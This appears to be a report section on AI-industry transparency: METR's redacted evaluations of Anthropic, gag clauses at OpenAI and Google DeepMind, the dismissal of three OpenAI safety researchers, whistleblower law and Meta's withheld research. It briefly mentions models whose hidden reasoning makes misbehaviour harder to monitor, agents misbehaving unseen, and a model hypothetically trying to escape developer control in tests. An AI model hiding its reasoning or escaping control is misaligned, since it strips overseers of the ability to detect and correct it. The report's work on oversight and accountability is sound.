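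Accounts of the exclusions differ. NDTV, which carried a Reuters report, describes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article, lists them as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can warn that a model's design looks dangerous without publishing the design, but it may never discover the danger if it cannot see the design.

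The privilege for legal advice could also limit what METR sees. Companies often ask lawyers to help investigate an incident, and if Anthropic applies the privilege broadly, METR might not see the most candid account of what happened.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at this level.
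- At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly.
- METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and the fullest access.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its review. In the meantime, readers of SecureBio's work have to take into account that Anthropic can stop its publication. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. A source said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

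Critics doubted that METR could hold Anthropic to account even with good access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too close to the company, too small and entirely dependent on Anthropic's consent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

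Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the objection, but not the point about consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove those supervisors because it dislikes their conclusions, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

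The size of the team is also a practical problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people could not audit a leading AI laboratory. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unexamined, but he still preferred the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped other companies would copy it. Krell's objection matters when reading a favourable report, because the team may have missed a problem in something it did not examine.

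### METR's heavily redacted November report

In November METR published the results of a separate investigation at Anthropic that had begun before the announcement of employee-like access. METR studied for about 11 weeks how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

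Anthropic could redact any private information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the investigation, sets out these rights and states that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

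This time METR said that it had published its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. The uncutnews.ch article *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the statement in German. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR provided a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D. Readers therefore lack some of the most relevant evidence about whether the trend will continue.

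Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot separate the commercial reason from the safety reason, because information that speeds up AI development is both valuable to the company and dangerous to share.

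METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR reached this unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions, so readers can conclude that Anthropic did not control its findings. They still have no way to check whether those findings were correct, and METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence.

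In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry for METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and scientists outside the industry have few other sources. Published evidence also exposes poor evaluators; without it, a company could hire a friendly one and publish its favourable verdict. She accepted that trade secrets and limited time make complete openness impossible, and noted that METR had not released the prompts or code it used in August.

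### Proposals for compulsory access

Outside evaluators in the United States have depended on companies' promises for access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators, but they still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms.

Some critics of the Hugging Face inquiry wanted a law requiring companies to admit outside investigators after any incident above a set level of severity. They modeled the idea on the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about losing access if they wrote a harsh report. They would still come across trade secrets, but the law could let a judge or an agency, rather than the company under investigation, settle disputes over redactions.

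Such a law would also have to make companies report incidents, and let someone check that they did. A plane crash is hard to hide, and the attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, but if agents misbehaved only on their developer's own computers, investigators might never learn of an incident they had a right to examine.

Cotra raised a different difficulty, which applies more to routine audits than to accident investigations. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thought the industry would eventually need common standards enforced on every company, but that evaluators should first concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. A law based on this view would give evaluators the right to see records and publish their findings, but would not set a passing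 standard until scientists knew how to define one.

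## Contracts that forbid criticism and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside evaluators, journalists and regulators learn about AI companies partly by talking to employees, who have usually signed contracts that limit what they may say, often before they had anything to report. OpenAI dropped its harshest exit terms in 2024, after a researcher risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign them. In November 2026, some of Google DeepMind's British staff were still protesting against a lifetime ban on criticism. By then OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, who believe it punished them for their safety work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

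### What each kind of contract blocks

Suppose a company designs a model that writes down less of its reasoning, which makes it harder for engineers to notice when the model misbehaves. A confidentiality agreement forbids an engineer there to reveal the design, because it is private information, but she may still tell a newspaper that she thinks her employer is careless. A non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism, even if she bases it entirely on published facts. If she has signed both, she can tell the public almost nothing useful about the risks her employer is taking.

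She can still warn people about AI in general. Fortune (2026) notes that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The statement revealed no secrets and criticised no company, so readers could not learn from it whose products were most dangerous.

A threat to someone's pay makes either restriction more effective. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which "vest", or become the employee's own, over several years. A company that can cancel vested shares does not need to sue a critic, because she stands to lose money she has earned. It can also use the threat to make her sign a non-disparagement agreement, as OpenAI did.

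### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as generally capable as a person. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed.

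Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI. Some explained why they left. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the others had no complaints or had promised not to criticize the company.

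After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2024 that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested shares, according to CapEdge.

By then anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators had asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. Such a restriction would be harder to defend than a ban on talking to the press, because a regulator can investigate a complaint without publishing the company's secrets.

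The duty of confidentiality remained after the non-disparagement clauses were dropped. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed both restrictions in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits and risks of their systems (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

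The letter asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way of reporting problems. The Verge reports that it also asked them to let current and former staff raise concerns with the public, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. The commitment not to retaliate would have covered people who published confidential information about risks, but only if other ways of raising the problem had failed.

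The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets, which makes the letter more moderate than its title suggests. But it did not resolve the case of the engineer with the worrying design, because a model's design may be both its developer's most valuable secret and the danger she wants to warn people about.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 21 October 2026, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to DeepMind's British contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK reports that Kirsch had objected to the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in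 September and that, by his account, nothing changed.

Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of people discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". The Washington Post reviewed one contract and found that the ban continued indefinitely after employment ended, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

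On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the clause no longer applies after they leave. Existing contracts did not change, and new employees still may not disparage Google while they work there.

British law already makes part of the clause void. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, no agreement between a worker and an employer can prevent the worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a threat to somebody's health or safety.

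Protection under the Act also depends on whom the worker tells, and is easiest to get if she tells her employer. To be protected if she goes to a newspaper, she must normally believe the information is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain. She must also have told her employer first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Going to the newspaper must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

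A DeepMind researcher with test results showing that a model was likely to injure people could therefore disclose them under these rules, whatever her contract said. Section 43J would probably not protect her for saying that Google's leaders are reckless or that the company should not work with armies, because a bare opinion may not contain the kind of information the Act protects. The clause could still stop much ordinary criticism.

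Kirsch complained that the clause contained no exemption for protected disclosures. Section 43J applies even without such an exemption, but an employee who reads only her contract would not know that. One DeepMind employee doubted that a court would enforce the ban but thought it would frighten colleagues anyway: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

According to NDTV, Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility. It also has internal channels for staff to raise concerns with senior leaders. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises her company may misjudge a risk or not know the full context. But Google could answer her publicly, and it is hard to see why it would need to silence her for life.

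Current staff want Google to amend their contracts because a promise not to enforce a clause gives them less certainty than deleting it would. If Google sued a former employee, she could probably use the promise in her defence, but she would have to hire a lawyer and prove what the executive had said. A later executive might also interpret the promise more narrowly. Google has dropped the lifetime ban for new staff, so it evidently does not think it needs the ban to run the laboratory.

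### Why OpenAI investigated three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety and had argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible to people. Modern models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and engineers read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

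The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the document.

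Korbak also had a reason to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings,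 all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

### The two accounts of the dismissals

In its first statement, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October the company added that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described publicly. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

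The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also deny being the source of the article about Astra. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but does not say they gave it to a journalist.

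Each researcher reports a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.
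- Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If so, either Wang misunderstood the reason she was given or OpenAI objected to something else, such as what she did afterwards. The spokeswoman also said the company had not approved Signal, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

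OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out who had leaked a secret design. Disappearing messages would make any employer's investigation harder, and a company may be unable to describe a breach publicly without repeating the secret. But as Korbak pointed out, security-conscious people routinely use disappearing messages. OpenAI had also asked him to work with METR. OpenAI could have given each researcher a confidential written explanation.

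The timing fits both accounts. The leak concerned designs that hide a model's reasoning, and the three researchers had campaigned against such designs while discussing them with outsiders. That would have given an honest investigator reason to question them first, but also a manager who wanted to get rid of critics reason to choose them.

Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether OpenAI had authorised it, and how the company treated other employees who did similar things. If OpenAI tolerated unapproved Signal chats among staff who did not criticise it, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely. Records showing that one of them had ignored a clear warning would support the company. Messages that have disappeared can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers. Balesni later said that part of him hoped for an innocent explanation, such as a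 badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for some of this evidence in a letter of 29 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

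### Fear among colleagues

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names. Seeing three people lose their jobs after outside contacts, with no clear public explanation of which contacts had broken the rules, would be enough to make employees more careful even if they did not believe the researchers' version.

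Earlier cases may have added to the worry. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, although he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases frighten other staff because almost nobody can prove retaliation.

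The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if the company was right to fire the researchers. An employee who knows she may discuss test results with METR, but not a model's design, can speak freely about the results.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but in November it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors may ask to speak to more staff,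 though this is unlikely to reassure an employee with a private worry about her manager.

### Whether the law protects disclosure of a dangerous design

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States mainly protect people who report violations of the law. The engineer from the earlier example wants to report a design that makes misbehaviour harder to detect, but the design may be legal. US trade-secret law would let her reveal the design in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation.

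Several newer or broader laws go further, as would a bill in Congress:

| Law | Whom it protects | Must the design break a law? | Whom the employee may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | No, if it creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
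| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including former ones | No, if it is likely to endanger health or safety | The employer or a suitable regulator; the press under stricter conditions |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Usually, though defeating the purpose of the rules also counts | The employer or an authority; the public in limited circumstances |
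| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | No, if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger | Chiefly the employer and federal officials |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law concerns catastrophic risks, with thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the hidden reasoning created a danger on that scale. She might have it if the model had already tried to escape its developer's control in tests, but a general worry that engineers would understand the model less well probably would not be enough.

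Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on her job. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but the engineer who designed the model might not, even if she understands the danger better, because assessing such risks is not part of her job. The law also leaves out contractors.

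SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that her protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule would not have helped Korbak, Balesni or Wang if OpenAI had fired them only for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is an authority to which employees can make protected disclosures under SB 53. Concerns they raised with their own managers might have been protected if the danger described was serious enough.

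The EU's AI Act relies on an older directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could therefore argue that a company broke the law by adopting an opaque design without studying the danger. If the company had studied the danger and reasonably decided to go ahead, her case for protection would be much weaker.

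AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Each new duty gives employees another possible violation to report, but these duties do not help an employee whose company has met them all and still built something dangerous.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more of these cases. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect people who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. An engineer would not need a safety job to be protected, and the bill would also cover contractors. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but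 it was still pending in November.

Under SB 53, a safety researcher may tell California's attorney general about a lawful model design if she reasonably believes it could cause a catastrophe. The attorney general may not be able to do much about it, because SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks but does not prescribe technical designs. A company that has followed its own published safety plan could keep building the model. The researcher would lose her legal protection if she gave the same information to newspapers.

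## What readers can infer from research they cannot see

Few employees will risk their jobs to disclose findings their company has withheld, so readers usually have to judge a product by the research the company publishes. That research can be good evidence, but taking it at face value would reward any company that hides bad results. Probability theory can help readers decide how much to discount published findings.

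### A worked example

Suppose a new chatbot has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. A study reports harm 80 per cent of the time if the chatbot is harmful and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. Out of 1,000 such chatbots, 500 would be harmful, and studies would report harm in 400 of them and miss it in 100. Studies of the 500 safe chatbots would find no harm in 400 and wrongly report harm in 100.

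A reader who sees one favourable study knows that the chatbot is one of the 500 that got a favourable result. Of those, 100 are harmful, so the probability of harm falls from 50 to 20 per cent. This is an application of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(harm | evidence) = P(evidence | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Here the sum is 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

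Now suppose the company ran five independent studies, and the reader learns only that at least one was favourable. All five studies of a harmful chatbot would report harm about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). So 336 of the 500 harmful chatbots would get at least one favourable study, as would practically all the safe ones. The probability that the chatbot is harmful is therefore 336 out of 836, or about 40 per cent. Even if the favourable study is flawless, it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only study run, because the company had five chances to get it.

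Readers sometimes know that a study exists but not what it found. If a company withholds only unfavourable results, the missing study must have reported harm. If half the favourable studies also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as trade secrets or an author who changed jobs, the study's absence is weaker evidence of harm.

| What the reader knows | Harmful chatbots that fit | Safe chatbots that fit | Probability of harm |
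|---|---|---|---|
| The only study was favourable | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| At least one of five studies was favourable | 336 | 500 | 40% |
| A study went unpublished, and the company withholds only unfavourable results | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| A study went unpublished, and the company also withholds half its favourable results | 450 | 300 | 60% |

These figures depend on several assumptions. If the five studies shared a method and always gave the same result, one favourable result would guarantee the other four, and the probability of harm would be 20 per cent again. If the starting assumption were that only one chatbot in ten is harmful, the 80 per cent in the table would fall to 31 per cent. The company's reason for withholding studies matters most, because it determines whether silence is evidence at all. If the company withheld studies without regard to their results, the reader's estimate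 would stay at 50 per cent.

Readers who only suspect that a company withheld studies should discount its published research less than readers who know it did. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the company ran one study or five should put the probability of harm at about 33 per cent after seeing a favourable one. The complaints about OpenAI's economic research justify roughly this kind of discount, since nobody has publicly identified a withheld study. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo justifies a smaller one, to the extent that it delays papers for competitive reasons regardless of their findings about harm.

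### How companies can shape the evidence

Technology companies can influence what the public knows about their products without committing fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe five ways to do so: burying research, publishing selectively, biasing a study's design, funding selected scientists and blocking access to data.

Technology companies may have more evidence of harm to conceal than other firms, because their products record what users do. Employees who remove dangerous posts learn which kinds appear and how often, without setting out to study harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru as evidence that companies conceal harms they have detected. It is a poor example, because "Stochastic Parrots" reviewed other people's published research and contained no secret Google findings.

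Selective publication leaves readers like someone who has heard about only one favourable study out of five. Meta's researchers have published papers reporting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves longevity and mobilises voters. Even if these findings are all true, they may mislead readers if studies of Facebook's harms stay inside the company.

A company that publishes everything can still mislead readers by designing studies that are unlikely to detect harm. If a study would detect a real harm only 40 per cent of the time instead of 80, a favourable result only lowers the probability of harm to 43 per cent. In many experiments on social media, participants give it up for a few weeks, although depression or extremism may take years to develop and may not fade within weeks. Twitter's researchers tested whether crowd-written fact-checks reduced engagement with misleading posts,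 but they measured engagement only after a fact-check had appeared, when most of the sharing was over. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during a study of the 2020 US election, and the published paper did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. Meta may only have wanted to protect the election, but the measures would still have distorted the results.

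Selective funding makes outside research less independent than it looks. A company can support scientists whose methods already tend to produce welcome answers, without telling them what to find. Drug companies once funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe, and some of those scientists became leaders in their field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not disclose the ties. A tie does not prove that a result is wrong, but the research with ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features, which companies design and control.

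A company can keep outsiders from doing the missing studies by blocking access to data. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenagers, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent of what other teenagers saw. The four laboratories cannot check that finding or look for others like it.

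Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, mostly about social media, and do not measure how common any of these practices is. They think the leaks so far point to much more hidden research. That is plausible, but people are most likely to leak the most damaging documents, so the rest may be milder.

### Meta's research on children

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' main example of buried research is the allegation that Meta hid risks to children who use its virtual-reality headsets. By September 2025, six researchers had alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research since 2021, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, worked at Meta for more than six years. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told the US Senate that lawyers said he could not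 run some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that they edited the results in almost every report he wrote after 2021.

The dispute over deletion centres on interviews about sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta's spokeswoman Dani Lever said that privacy rules require the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* reports that she called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn replies that the researchers never interviewed the child or recorded anything that would identify the child, and that in any case the mother consented.

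If he is right about the consent, the reason Lever gave does not apply. Even if he is wrong, Meta could have deleted the recording to protect the child's privacy and preserved the warning in an anonymous note of what the family had reported.

Meta also said that its lawyers never edit results, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn answers that the whistleblowers carried out many of those studies, under the restrictions they were complaining about. The number shows that Meta did not ban such research, but the whistleblowers had never alleged a ban. Readers would learn more if Meta said how many of the studies found harm and how many it published.

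Lawsuits have revealed a separate study of Facebook, Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. A court filing by US school districts alleges that Meta then ended the project and told staff that press coverage of the company had tainted the results, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the districts of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

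Meta's objection has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But a week without Facebook is also very short, which could have hidden some of the harm. Meta could have published the result with both warnings. At least one of its researchers thought the finding was sound. Carrier Management (2025) reports that another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies knowing cigarettes "were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

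In March 2026 a New Mexico jury considered related claims and found that Meta had broken consumer law. The accusations included hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and children's mental health (Associated Press, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The case concerned Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it did not settle the allegations about virtual reality. In August, without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which they obtained through the courts.

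### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies with tobacco firms, which concealed evidence of harm for decades, and with Exxon, whose scientists had accurately predicted global warming since the late 1970s. They argue that a company has the strongest reason to hide a harm when removing it would make the company unprofitable.

Meta fits that description less well than Exxon did, because Meta can redesign an app, while no company can sell petrol that burns without producing carbon dioxide. Platformer reports that the attorneys general presented evidence that Meta expected to lose 1 per cent of its advertising revenue if it hid the number of "likes" on posts, and that Meta then declined to make this the default. Meta maintains that its research on hiding likes was inconclusive. If Meta did conceal a harm it could have reduced so cheaply, it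 had less of an excuse than Exxon.

Meta's hidden evidence was also weaker than Exxon's. In one of Meta's internal surveys, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*. That is worrying, but people can be wrong about what causes their feelings, whereas years of temperature records have confirmed Exxon's forecasts.

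A technology company's secrecy can do more to prevent discovery than an oil or tobacco company's. Independent scientists could measure the climate and count cases of lung cancer without help from Exxon or a cigarette maker, but they cannot see what Instagram shows each teenager or what millions of people ask a chatbot. Leaks have partly made up for this. The public learned of Meta's 2019 research on body image in 2021, whereas asbestos and oil companies kept their findings quiet for decades.

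How well the comparison with Exxon fits AI depends on the harm. Developers can often fix a chatbot that leaks private data, so they have little reason to keep the flaw secret forever. Job losses are closer to Exxon's problem, because some customers buy AI so they can employ fewer people.

### Measuring the gap from outside

Researchers can look for subjects on which companies publish surprisingly little, although they cannot count papers they have never seen. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Papers with authors from several institutions counted fractionally towards each. The search found 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 per cent of the universities' output).

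| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Companies published 67 papers on these subjects, a modest shortfall from the 93 or so they would have published at the universities' rate. The differences between subjects are more revealing than the total. Companies did proportionally more work than universities on factual and coding errors, which make a product harder to sell, and much less on misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

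This is weak evidence of suppression. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's own website. More importantly, they could not tell whether companies had withheld research on misinformation or never done it, which would also leave readers without evidence but would not involve hiding a result.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the risks companies had warned investors about with what later went wrong. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a person's.

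Company filings from before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. In 44.5 per cent it disclosed the risk both times, and in 5 per cent only afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

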